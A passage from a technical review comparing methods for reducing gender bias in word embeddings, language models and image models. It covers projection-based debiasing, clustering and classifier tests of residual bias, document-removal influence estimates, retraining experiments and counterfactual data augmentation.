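| Clusters matching original bias (%) | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
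| Classifier accuracy (%) | 98.3 | 88.9 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Neighbour correlation, vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Debiasing lowered every figure, but none came close to chance. GN-GloVe did better than hard debiasing in the clustering test and worse in the classification test. Wang and colleagues later found that GN-GloVe's clustering score is 88.5 per cent if the user deletes the reserved gender entry and 99.9 per cent if the user keeps it.

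Gonen and Goldberg then ran three versions of WEAT, using first names to represent men and women because debiasing already deals with explicit pairs such as "he" and "she". All three associations were still statistically significant in both the hard-debiased embedding and GN-GloVe. For career and family, the p-values were below 0.0001 in both. For mathematics and the arts, they were 0.00016 after hard debiasing and 0.00031 in GN-GloVe. For science and the arts, they were 0.047 and 0.0064, respectively.

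A p-value does not show how large an association is. Wang and colleagues measured effect sizes with nearly the same word lists. In word2vec vectors, hard debiasing only slightly reduced the effect for career and family (from 1.89 to 1.80), reduced it more for mathematics and the arts (1.82 to 1.57), and nearly halved it for science and the arts (1.57 to 0.83).

### Why the words stay together

Gonen and Goldberg agree that hard debiasing completely removes the gender direction from neutral words. They object that this direction only indicates a word's gender association, which other parts of the vector also reflect.

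The invented vectors from the earlier explanation of neutralising show how this can happen. Each vector's first entry is its component along the gender direction, and "nurse" starts at (−0.48, 0.64, 0.6). The table adds two more jobs.

| Word | Before | After neutralising | Similarity to "nurse" before | Similarity to "nurse" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.48, 0.64, 0.6) | (0, 0.73, 0.68) | 1 | 1 |
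| receptionist | (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| captain | (0.48, 0.64, −0.6) | (0, 0.73, −0.68) | −0.18 | 0.06 |

After neutralising, the similarity to each pronoun is 0.58 for "nurse" and "captain" and 0.48 for "receptionist", so none of the three has any direct bias. But "nurse" and "receptionist" are as similar as before, because their second and third entries already agreed, and "captain" is still far from both. A clustering algorithm would group "nurse" with "receptionist", the two jobs that used to lean female. A classifier trained only on "nurse" and "captain" could use the sign of the third entry to label "receptionist" correctly as a job that had leaned female.

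The same thing happens with any two word vectors w and v, because their similarity has two parts:

$$w \cdot v = (w \cdot g)(v \cdot g) + w_\perp \cdot v_\perp$$

Neutralising removes the component of each word vector along the gender direction $g$, which deletes the product $(w \cdot g)(v \cdot g)$ from the dot product of two words $w$ and $v$. This product is usually small. Occupations in the Google News embedding have an average overlap of 0.08 with $g$, so the product for a typical pair is about 0.006. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 has a similarly small effect. Most pairs of neutral words therefore keep nearly the same similarity, and most words keep their neighbours.

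### A shared stereotype or a shared topic

The third entry in the example could represent a stereotype about women's work or the fact that nurses and receptionists both deal with the public, and we can't tell which from the vectors. Real embeddings have the same problem, because Gonen and Goldberg chose their words by original bias, and gender overlaps with topic. The most male words in the Google News embedding were "rookie", "burly", "hero", "training camp" and "journeyman". The least male of the 500 included "teammates" and "knee surgery". Many of these are sports terms, and an embedding without gender stereotypes should still put "rookie" near "training camp".

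Bolukbasi and colleagues explicitly wanted hard debiasing to keep associations within stereotyped categories, such as words about fashion or football, while reducing associations that come from gender. A method that achieved both aims could still do badly in the clustering test. Ravfogel and colleagues, who included Gonen and Goldberg, acknowledge a similar problem with bias by neighbours. "Chemist" may count as male only because it is close to other scientific words that originally leaned male.

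The clustering test also uses only the 1,000 most extreme words, about 4 per cent of the hard-debiased vocabulary, so its score is weak evidence about ordinary words. The neighbour correlations cover the whole vocabulary but have no obvious target value. George, Chew and Needell point out in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* that nobody knows how widely stereotyped words should be scattered, since people can partly guess a word's stereotype from its legitimate meaning. Reaching a correlation of zero might therefore require separating words that belong together.

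These objections weaken the claim that debiased vectors still contain stereotypes, but they do less to weaken Gonen and Goldberg's practical concern that a program could use the surviving information as a proxy for gender. In their example, a classifier trained on past hiring decisions learns to favour men because of words on their résumés, without being given any candidate's gender. Sports vocabulary could have this effect even if the words' vectors are close together for legitimate reasons.

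Kumar, Bhotia and Chakraborty (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, tried to separate the two kinds of similarity. Their measure counts a neighbour as biased only if removing the gender direction would reduce its similarity to the word by more than a set proportion. This would exclude most sports terms that are close because of sport. But like the original measure of indirect bias, it treats only similarity along that direction as gender-related. In the invented example, removing the direction slightly increases the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist", so the measure would not count them as biased neighbours even if their third entries agreed only because of a stereotype.

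### Attempts to remove the remaining traces

If traces of gender survive in other directions, removing more directions should help. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the tests after applying INLP, their method for removing a series of learned directions. The match between clusters and gender, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 100 to 0.31, and none of the three WEAT associations with names remained significant. A small neural network could still recover gender from these vectors, so passing the clustering test does not mean that the gender information is gone.

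Double-Hard Debias, from Wang and colleagues, removes one extra direction that they link to word frequency. Its clustering scores for the 1,000 most biased words were much closer to 50 than those of hard debiasing.

| Vectors | Original (%) | Hard debiasing (%) | Double-Hard Debias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100.0 | 68.1 | 59.5 |
| word2vec | 99.3 | 79.8 | 56.7 |

The scores somewhat overstate the improvement, because the method uses the same clustering test to choose the extra direction. The improvement also did not carry over to the career and family version of WEAT, where the effect size in GloVe vectors was 1.81 originally, 1.55 after hard debiasing and 1.53 after Double-Hard Debias.

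Vargas and Cotterell repeated the classification test with their kernel version of hard debiasing, using the same numbers of training and test words as Gonen and Goldberg. In word2vec vectors, accuracy fell from 97.4 per cent to 70.2 per cent with the linear method and 71.6 per cent with a Gaussian kernel. In GloVe vectors, it fell from 97.8 per cent to 75.7 and 75.4 per cent respectively. The Laplace kernel did much worse on GloVe, leaving accuracy at 91.4 per cent. The linear and Gaussian versions also left almost the same bias by neighbours for professions, with correlations of 0.675 and 0.678 in word2vec.

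A likely reason is that both versions learn what to remove from the same few word pairs, such as "he" and "she". Curvature in the differences within those pairs may be unrelated to the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist".

The results for ordinary hard debiasing also vary from paper to paper. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier recovered the original bias from word2vec vectors with 88.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.2 per cent for Vargas and Cotterell. Gonen and Goldberg's clustering score was 92.5 per cent, compared with 79.8 per cent for Wang and colleagues. Differences in procedure may explain the gaps. Vargas and Cotterell neutralised every word, including gendered ones, and skipped equalising, while Wang and colleagues did not rescale the vectors to length 1. In all three papers, gender was recoverable well above chance, but no single figure measures how much gender information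 remains after hard debiasing.

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) reports a similar pattern in image vectors. After a debiasing method had replaced 100 of the 512 entries in each vector, a linear probe still recognised gender in photographs of faces with 94 per cent accuracy.

### Testing indirect stereotypes directly

George and colleagues built a case in which a shared topic cannot be the explanation. They added 32,000 artificial sentences, each with a pronoun, an adjective and a noun, to three million real ones. They made up 20 adjectives and 20 nouns for these sentences and assigned half of each to women and half to men. Each feminine adjective occurred 100 times with each feminine noun, 90 of them in a sentence with "she". Masculine pairs followed the same pattern with "he". Each mixed pair occurred only 60 times, half with each pronoun.

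GloVe vectors trained on this text linked adjectives to nouns of the same gender with a WEAT effect size of 1.998, where the maximum is 2. The words had no meaning outside the text, so shared stereotypes alone can make neutral words group together. The experiment does not show how much of the grouping in real text comes from shared stereotypes.

In real text, one sentence can contain two stereotypes. If writers describe men as handsome more often than women, and engineers are more often men, then "handsome" will occur near "engineer" more often than "sentimental" does. Making the pronouns equally common would not change this. George and colleagues tested for such links by replacing the gendered words in WEAT with adjectives that people associate with men or women. In ordinary GloVe vectors, the median effect size over ten training runs was 1.14 for stereotyped professions, 1.31 for mathematics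 and the arts, and 1.29 for science and the arts. A shared topic is a less obvious explanation for a link between adjectives and school subjects than for a link between "rookie" and "training camp".

Their remedy, called BIRM, adjusts the co-occurrence counts before training, so it is not a post-hoc method. It estimates how often a word a would occur near a word b if b had no gender association:

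$$P(a, b') \approx \sum_{x} P(a \mid b, s = x)\, P(s = x)\, P(b)$$

Here b′ is the hypothetical neutral version of b, and s indicates whether the surrounding text leans male, female or neither. Suppose writers are three times as likely to call a male engineer handsome as a female one, and "engineer" refers to a man twice as often as a woman. If "engineer" referred to men and women equally often, "handsome" would occur near it 6/7 as often as it does now.

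In the artificial sentences, this formula should remove the indirect stereotype completely. A feminine noun occurs with a given feminine adjective 6.25 per cent of the time and with a given masculine one 3.75 per cent of the time. Giving the sentences with "he" and "she" equal weight makes both figures 5 per cent. In practice, the median effect size fell only from 1.998 to 1.41. One possible reason is that BIRM has to estimate the gender of each context from the surrounding words, including stereotyped ones. WEAT's scaling can also make a small remaining difference look large.

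The reductions on real words were also modest. The median effect fell to 0.81 for professions, 1.14 for mathematics and the arts, and 1.15 for science and the arts. Across training runs, the results on the last two tests overlapped considerably with those of ordinary GloVe.

### What each removed direction costs

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi examined what happens when gender components are removed one after another in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (June 2026). As in hard debiasing, they extracted principal components from gendered word pairs. The first component accounted for about 48 per cent of the variation, the first five for nearly 80 per cent and the first ten for more than 93 per cent. They then removed the components from GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors, both cumulatively and individually.

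Removing the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero in all three embeddings, and removing more had little further effect. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as more components were removed, and no single component accounted for the scores. Kresin and colleagues concluded that direct bias lies mostly along one direction, while the associations that WEAT measures are spread over many.

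The result for direct bias follows from the definition of direct bias. The WEAT result is better evidence because the procedure does not guarantee it. It also fits the earlier finding that an association between names and career words remains after the main gender direction is removed.

Kresin and colleagues used two measures of damage. One is the average distance that vectors move, which grew with each component removed. It could not have done otherwise, since the squared distance is the sum of the squared components that the method deletes:

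$$\lVert v - v' \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v \cdot u_i)^2$$

The other measure is the share of a word's nearest neighbours that stay the same. This share declined overall as Kresin and colleagues removed more components, which they interpret as a loss of meaning. But a changed neighbour can be an improvement. If "nurse" loses "receptionist" as a neighbour and gains "physician", the change counts as damage, although a developer may want exactly that. INLP removed far more directions, and its vectors agreed better with human judgements of similarity than before. Kresin and colleagues also present the damage as normalised curves, so it is hard to judge how much a program that uses the vectors would lose. They found no number of components that was best for every embedding and measure.

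### From recoverable information to its use

Newer language models also encode stereotypes in sentences that never mention gender. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained linear probes on sentences with explicit gender words, using BERT, Qwen2.5-7B and four sizes of GPT-2. They tested the probes on 160 sentences about 16 professions that contained no such words. Given one sentence about a male-dominated job and one about a female-dominated job, the probes ranked the two correctly with a probability of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained directly on the neutral sentences separated the two kinds of job perfectly, but with so few professions, they may have only learned to recognize each job.

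Failing to detect an attribute with a probe is much weaker evidence than detecting it. Hai and Li calculated that if only 30 per cent of sentences contain a gender word and the rest carry no information about gender, even the best possible classifier would score about 0.755. With 300 sentences, their probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73 across gender, race, religion and age. If fewer than about 5 per cent of sentences are informative, a 300-sentence test cannot reliably distinguish a model that encodes gender from one that does not. A probe may therefore fail to detect an attribute after debiasing only because the researchers had too few informative examples.

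A successful probe shows only that the information is available. Suppose an employer trains a classifier on past hiring decisions, using the neutralised vectors in the invented example. If the employer tended to hire people whose résumés contained words like "captain", the classifier would reproduce that preference by learning to penalise a positive third entry. If past decisions had depended only on the second entry, training on enough varied examples would give the third entry a weight near zero, and the surviving gender information would not affect who gets hired. The vectors are identical in both cases, so inspecting them cannot show whether a classifier will use that information.

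## What happens when text is removed or balanced and the model is retrained

Post-hoc methods start from vectors that already contain stereotypes, which is one reason traces of them remain after correction. Editing the text and retraining can keep the model from learning some of them. In static embeddings, deleting a few well-chosen documents can change a bias score substantially. In language models, edits usually improve the score they target, but scores for other groups sometimes get worse, and part of the improvement can come from the extra training rather than the edits.

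### Tracing a bias score back to documents

Brunet and colleagues estimated how much each document in a corpus contributes to an embedding's bias. They defined the differential bias of a document p as

$$\Delta_p B = B(w) - B(\tilde{w})$$

Here B is a bias measure such as WEAT, w is the embedding learned from the whole corpus, and $\tilde{w}$ is the one learned without p. Measuring this directly would take a separate training run for every document, and the New York Times corpus has 1.4 million articles.

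They used an influence function instead, which estimates how a model's best parameters would shift if some of the training data changed. At the end of training, the slope of the loss is zero. Removing a document changes the loss, so the slope at the old parameters is no longer zero. Dividing the new slope by the curvature of the loss gives the distance the parameters must move to make it zero again. With many parameters, the curvature is a matrix called the Hessian, with one row and one column per parameter, and the calculation needs its inverse. For the New York Times vocabulary of 213,687 words, GloVe has about 86 million parameters, far too many to invert the Hessian.

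Brunet and colleagues made the problem manageable by treating the context vectors and the bias terms as constants. In GloVe's loss, a word's vector interacts with other words only through their context vectors. If those stay fixed, the best vector for "engineer" depends only on the row for "engineer" in the co-occurrence table. The Hessian then splits into one small block per word, with 200 rows and 200 columns for vectors of 200 entries, and each vector can be updated separately:

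$$\tilde{w}_i \approx w_i - \frac{1}{V} H_i^{-1}\left[\nabla L(\tilde{X}_i) - \nabla L(X_i)\right]$$

$X_i$ is the word's row of counts, $\tilde{X}_i$ is the same row without the document, V is the size of the vocabulary, L is the word's share of the loss and $H_i$ is the word's block. The science and arts version of WEAT uses 32 words, so each document requires at most 32 updates. Some parameters are held constant in this estimate, but the original training adjusts all of them.

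The invented counts for "engineer" can illustrate the update. Suppose that vectors have a single entry, that the context vectors of "his" and "her" are 1 and −1, and that both cells have the same weight and bias terms. With 80 occurrences near "his" and 20 near "her", the best position for "engineer" is half of log(80/20), or 0.69. Deleting a document that contains ten of the 80 makes the slope of the loss at that point 0.27. Dividing the slope by the curvature, which is 4, gives a shift of 0.07, so "engineer" moves to 0.63. Solving the problem again with counts of 70 and 20 gives the same position. In real GloVe, the update and retraining give slightly different answers, because the weights depend on the counts and retraining also moves the context vectors.

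### How well the predictions matched retraining

The tests used 29,344 Simple English Wikipedia articles and two decades of New York Times articles. One bias associated science with men and the arts with women. The other, which few people would object to, associated musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones. The effect of a single article is too small to detect because WEAT scores vary between training runs on identical text. Brunet and colleagues therefore removed sets of 10 to 10,000 articles and trained five new embeddings on the remaining text each time.

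Predicted and actual scores correlated almost perfectly, with an r² of at least 0.985 for each combination of corpus and bias. Of the 40 sets chosen for their predicted influence, 38 changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random sets. The correlation is high partly because half of the chosen sets were meant to raise the score and half to lower it, which spread the results widely. The method underestimated the change when the bias reversed direction, but it ranked the sets correctly and found influential articles much better than a simpler method based on word counts. The table shows how far the science and arts score fell on the Wikipedia corpus. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the association reversed.

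| Articles removed | Fall when counts chose the articles | Fall when influence chose them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 40% |
| 30 | 23% | 57% |
| 100 | 50% | 147% |
| 300 | 67% | 187% |

Removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07 per cent, from the New York Times corpus reversed the sign of the WEAT score of GloVe vectors. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, under 1 per cent of the corpus, also reduced the score of vectors from a different algorithm, word2vec, from 1.35 to 0.11. The vectors did about as well on analogy puzzles as before.

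Most of the influential articles affected the bias in ways that made sense. Articles that increased it included obituaries of male astronomers and a report on 60 new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men. Articles that reduced it included interviews with female scientists and a piece on the glass ceiling in astronomy. A developer who wanted a lower score would therefore be deleting accurate reports about scientists rather than prejudiced statements. A few effects were puzzling, such as that of an events guide that increased the bias even though it mentioned a women's science group.

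### Whether the bias fell or only the score

Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers". "Astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their WEAT lists, and a rare word's vector depends on few sentences, so it moves easily. The logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for most of the variation in how far it moved relative to the other test words (r² = 0.828). WEAT averages over only eight words in each list, so moving one or two of them a long way can change the result. Brunet and colleagues describe this as an exploitable weakness, and they think it helps explain how so few articles could reverse the score.

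Choosing which documents to delete by a metric can therefore improve the score without removing the bias. The other 99.93 per cent of the newspaper still contains nearly all the sentences that link common science words to men. Critics say the same of projection, but the criticism may apply even more strongly to deletion, because projection corrects every neutral word, while deleting articles about astronomy mainly affects a few.

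There is some evidence against this reading. When Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 articles, the science and arts words also shifted in the expected direction along a gender axis, a different measure. Since the axis and the test words came from the same WEAT lists, this does not show what happened to the rest of the vocabulary. The clustering tests could have shown this, but they did not run them.

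### From word vectors to language models

Influence estimates are less dependable for large language models. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies have found that the estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data. A likely reason is that the theory assumes a convex loss, with a single lowest point. GloVe meets this condition once the context vectors are fixed, but a deep network does not. Different families of methods can also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose the method that supports their preferred claim about the data.

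Retraining avoids the need for an estimate, and researchers can reduce the computation by repeating only part of the training. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a set of language models with public training data, includes an early example. The researchers repeated the last 7 per cent of training for four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the same text but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. On WinoBias, a test of whether a model matches pronouns to professions by stereotype, all four became less stereotyped, and the largest now chose the anti-stereotyped answer more often than the stereotyped one. Their performance on ordinary text barely dropped. The edit is extreme, though, because it removes every masculine pronoun from the last part of training, so the experiment is more a test of cause and effect than a remedy.

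Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made a more selective change to the training of OLMo 2, a newer open model. They picked out WinoBias sentences that the model understood correctly only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. They then searched one stretch of the training data for documents that mentioned the professions in these sentences, and switched the stereotyped pronouns to the other gender. They repeated that stretch of training three times with the edited text and compared the results with repeated runs on the unedited text.

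The gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences narrowed in both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter model, for both male-dominated and female-dominated professions. The gap did not close, so pronouns near professions in recent text are only one source of the bias. Earlier training data and indirect associations are other plausible sources. The models trained on the edited text only briefly, for 500 steps in the smaller model and 150 in the larger, and were measured immediately afterwards, so it is unclear how long the effect would last once training returned to ordinary text.

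The data a model sees early in training seems to matter a great deal. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured bias at more than 780 points in the training of several models. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the bias scores rose most steeply in the first 7 per cent of pretraining, about when the model learned basic language skills, and changed little afterwards. The model's preferences also came to match the word associations in its training text. They concluded that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. The *Pythia* experiment complicates this conclusion, because a large enough change in the last 7 per cent of the data did alter the bias. The scores may level off partly because the text stays equally stereotyped throughout training.

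### Side effects on other groups

Most of these experiments measure only the bias that they set out to reduce. Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, also checked what happened to other groups. They edited the English Wikipedia in three ways:

- removing sentences that a classifier flagged as stereotyping a group;
- removing every sentence that mentioned the group;
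- swapping references to two groups, such as women and men.

The six groups were women, men, Black people, white people, Christians and Muslims. The researchers trained two small models, TinyBERT and GPT-2, on the edited text, both from scratch and by further training an existing model. They then scored the models on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

The StereoSet score for the target group usually moved towards the neutral value of 50. But when GPT-2 was trained from scratch with references to religions swapped, for example, its score for Muslims rose from 56.0 to 59.2. Scores for other groups moved in both directions. Removing sentences that stereotyped men, for instance, raised TinyBERT's score for Black people from 53.2 to 56.5. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern in these side effects. The models' attention, a measure of which words they draw on, hardly changed.

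In at least part of the data, removing stereotypes about one group helped other groups more often than it harmed them. When the two models were trained from scratch on the full Wikipedia without the flagged sentences, all 12 scores for the targeted groups moved closer to 50. Of the 60 scores for other groups, 38 also moved closer, 21 moved further away and one stayed the same. A developer could not have known in advance which groups would be harmed.

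They ran one test on a larger model, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, training it further on Wikipedia without any sentences that mention women.

| StereoSet score (50 is neutral) | LLaMA-2 | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 70.7 | 66.3 |
| Men | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| Black people | 64.1 | 65.4 |
| White people | 67.7 | 65.1 |
| Christians | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Muslims | 59.5 | 55.5 |
| Overall | 64.6 | 63.0 |

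The scores for Black people and Christians rose by about 1.3 points each, which Zheng and colleagues present as evidence that side effects persist in large models. But they used a single random seed throughout, and acknowledge that their results show the direction of changes, not their statistical significance. Yahia and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much scores vary between seeds. They compared ten versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in their seeds. The overall scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 points on StereoSet and 1.21 on CrowS-Pairs. Scores for narrower categories varied much more, with the score for stereotypes about physical appearance differing by up to 19.4 points between seeds.

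The comparison is imperfect, because results probably vary less when one finished model is trained further than when models are trained from scratch. Even so, a rise of 1.3 points is too small to interpret from one run. The score for Christians also seems to depend on very few sentences, since it mostly changed in steps of about 1.2 points in the further-trained GPT-2 models. One or two sentences could therefore account for the whole rise in LLaMA-2.

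The score for women fell more, by 4.4 points, but the score for Muslims fell by almost as much, although nobody had removed text about Muslims. Both changes could come partly from further training on Wikipedia, regardless of which sentences were removed. A comparison with LLaMA-2 trained further on the unedited Wikipedia would have shown whether they do, but the only comparison is with the original model.

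TinyBERT's results on CrowS-Pairs have the same problem. The religion score was 46.7 for the baseline and between 60.0 and 62.9 for all six models trained from scratch without the flagged sentences. Six edits aimed at different groups are unlikely to have had nearly the same effect on religion, so the rise probably comes from some other difference between the baseline and the retrained models.

A similar caution applies to experiments that leave out whole sources of text. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on versions of Dolma, a large open corpus. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50 on both benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions on them. Leaving out any of the sources tested raised the religion score on StereoSet. The model trained on the full corpus may have happened to score low, which is a simpler explanation than every source lowering the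 score.

These studies are good reason for developers to measure bias against every group after editing the training text, but they are much weaker evidence that deleting stereotypes about one group causes stereotypes about another.

### Separating cleaner data from extra training

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, included the missing comparison by training three existing models further, separately on a text collection and on a debiased version of it. Their pipeline removes strongly stereotyped sentences and adds gender-swapped copies of others, after a language model has checked the grammar and the facts. In the data itself, this reduced a measure of the imbalance between male and female words from 0.216 to 0.080, where 0 is balanced and 0.5 is the maximum. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

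| Measure | Ideal | No further training | Original text | Debiased text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.55 |
| BBQ, ambiguous gender questions | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 50 | 64.1 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Sentences about stereotypically male jobs | 0 | 0.290 (male) | 0.304 (male) | 0.026 (female) |
| Sentences about stereotypically female jobs | 0 | 0.211 (female) | 0.100 (female) | 0.245 (female) |
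| HellaSwag, a test of general ability (%) | 100 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 54.6 |

On the first three benchmarks, the model trained on the original text, stereotypes included, scored as less biased than the model trained on the debiased text, and both scored as less biased than the untouched model. A researcher who compared only the debiased and untouched models would have credited the debiasing with gains that came from further training. Görge and colleagues point out that many published studies leave out the model trained on the original text, and recommend always testing all three models.

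When the models completed sentences about stereotypically male jobs, training on the debiased text almost eliminated their strong preference for male completions, which training on the original text did not do. For stereotypically female jobs, the preference for female completions grew, probably because the pipeline adds copies only for the underrepresented gender. It turned sentences about men into sentences about women but not the reverse, so the models were trained on more examples of women in every kind of job. In the two smaller models, this pushed even the stereotypically male jobs towards female completions.

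The collection has only 18.7 million tokens (words or parts of words), a tiny fraction of what these models had already been trained on. The experiment therefore shows only how hard it is to undo a stereotype with a small amount of clean text.

Further training on balanced text can have a large effect on a narrower measure of bias, based on the probabilities a model assigns to gendered words when it fills in a blank. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) describes BERT models further pretrained on text balanced by counterfactual data augmentation. In the smaller BERT, bias between "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08, and between "his" and "her" from 2.51 to 0.36, without harming performance on other tasks. A strong effect is expected because augmentation normally swaps these same words.

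### Balanced labels on images

The limits of balancing are easier to see in images, because a photograph contains far more than is labelled. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, studied two collections of photographs of people: COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object, and imSitu, which has labels for actions such as cooking. They trained a small neural network, called an attacker, to guess a person's gender from an image's labels alone. Its accuracy is the dataset leakage, and 50 per cent is chance. They then trained another attacker to guess gender from an image-recognition model's predictions. The second attacker's accuracy is the model leakage.

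A model that makes mistakes should reveal less than the true labels do. To make the comparison fair, they added random errors to the labels until these were only as accurate as the model. The bias amplification is the model leakage minus the leakage from these degraded labels:

$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$$

where a is the shared level of accuracy. They next discarded images until each label occurred about equally often with men and with women.

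| Training images | Number | Dataset leakage (%) | Model leakage (%) | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2 | 63.2 | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3 | 76.9 | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0 | 74.8 | 21.6 |

Balancing removed nearly all the information about gender from the labels, but the models' predictions still revealed gender, and amplification did not fall. Wang and colleagues propose that this happens because images contain unlabelled features. Suppose a collection shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking scenes. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole collection, the model will predict cooking too often for women. Similarly, in text, "nurse" can stay associated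 with women through "receptionist" after a developer has balanced the pronouns.

The result is somewhat less bleak than the paper's title suggests. Model leakage fell by 7 points on COCO, though by only 2 on imSitu. The comparison also favours finding amplification, because the attacker using the model's outputs was given numerical scores, while the attacker using the dataset's labels was given only whether each label was present. The models had already been trained on another image collection, ImageNet, which nobody had balanced, so this experiment, like those on the language models, tests balanced data only late in training.

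Discarding images to balance COCO lowered mean average precision, a measure of how well the model recognises objects, from 58.2 to 48.2. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict gender from the model's internal vectors, while the model is trained to prevent this and still recognise objects. With all the COCO images, this method reduced model leakage to 64.9 per cent, almost as far as balancing had, but precision fell only to 56.4. Applying it to the balanced images reduced leakage to 54.9 per cent, the lowest of any combination, but precision fell to 43.7.

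## Direct comparisons of the two approaches

Most experiments test only one approach and use their own corpora, word lists and procedures, so their results are hard to compare. A few studies have run the same tests on both. For word vectors, correcting the vectors by projection reduced direct bias slightly more, while swapping names in the training text did more to break up gendered clusters. Neither made gender hard to recover. For language models, which approach does better depends on the benchmark, and most comparisons use swapped text only to further train a model that has already been trained.

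### Eight treatments of the same word vectors

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word2vec on Wikipedia and on Gigaword, a large collection of news articles, and compared eight treatments with no treatment. Five edited the text before training:

- CDA with a plain swap of gendered words;
- CDA and CDS with the rule that leaves words about named people unchanged;
- CDA and CDS with the Names Intervention, which swaps first names as well.

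The other three were versions of hard debiasing. The first removed a single principal component, as in the original method. This component accounted for just over 40 per cent of the variation within the gendered pairs, compared with 60 per cent in the Google News vectors, so the second version removed two. The third also equalised 2,500 pairs of first names.

The table shows WEAT effect sizes for associations between men and mathematics or science, and between women and the arts. Zero is neutral, and a negative value means that the association reversed.

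| Treatment | Gigaword, maths | Gigaword, science | Wikipedia, maths | Wikipedia, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| Plain CDA | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| CDS with names | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| Projection, two components | −0.73 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Projection with names | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.46 | −0.42 |

Hall Maudslay and colleagues conclude that projection generally reduced direct bias slightly more than CDS. On Gigaword's mathematics test, however, two-component projection overshot zero and ended up further from it than names-based CDS did. Projection had a clearer advantage in the career and family test, where first names represent gender. On Gigaword, names-based CDS reduced that effect from 1.74 to 1.45, while two-component projection reduced it to 1.15, and projection that also equalised names reduced it to 0.59.

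Plain CDA hardly changed the Wikipedia scores, which is surprising because it gives "he" and "she" almost the same contexts. WEAT's scaling may partly explain this, since it can turn small remaining differences into a large score even when the vectors for "he" and "she" are nearly identical.

### Gender remains recoverable after the best data-side treatment

To measure indirect bias, Hall Maudslay and colleagues adapted Gonen and Goldberg's tests. They sorted the 1,000 words that were originally most biased into two clusters and measured how well the clusters matched gender with the V-measure (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). Names-based CDS reduced this score by 58 per cent on Gigaword, to 0.420, and by 39 per cent on Wikipedia, to 0.609. Versions of CDA and CDS without name swaps did significantly worse, and projection with names reduced the score by only 11 per cent on Gigaword and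 1 per cent on Wikipedia.

These percentages exaggerate the improvement, because the V-measure falls steeply with the first few errors. If the clusters are equal in size and errors are equally common in both, a score of 0.420 means that about 86 per cent of the words are still grouped by their original gender, compared with about 92 per cent for a score of 0.609.

The choice of words may also have favoured name swapping. Gonen and Goldberg excluded capitalised words, and therefore names. Hall Maudslay and colleagues converted their text to lower case and describe no filter for names, so the 1,000 words may include some. Swapping "Tom" with a female name brings the two vectors together, while equalising is designed to keep them on opposite sides of the gender direction.

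The classification test gives the most important result for comparing the two approaches. Names-based CDS did better than every other treatment, yet a classifier still recovered the original gender association of 88.9 per cent of the test words on the Wikipedia corpus. Gonen and Goldberg happened to get the same figure for hard-debiased Google News vectors, using different words and a different corpus. Their main criticism of post-hoc debiasing therefore also applies to the best method that changes the training data.

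These traces probably come from links among neutral words, which swapping leaves in place. Late correction, the usual explanation for traces that remain after projection, cannot be the cause here because the model learned these vectors from text in which names and pronouns were already balanced. Some of the links among neutral words are legitimate. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that "engineer" and "car" may both be stereotypically male and still belong together for reasons unrelated to gender, so they do not aim to remove every indirect association.

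### The cost to legitimate gender information

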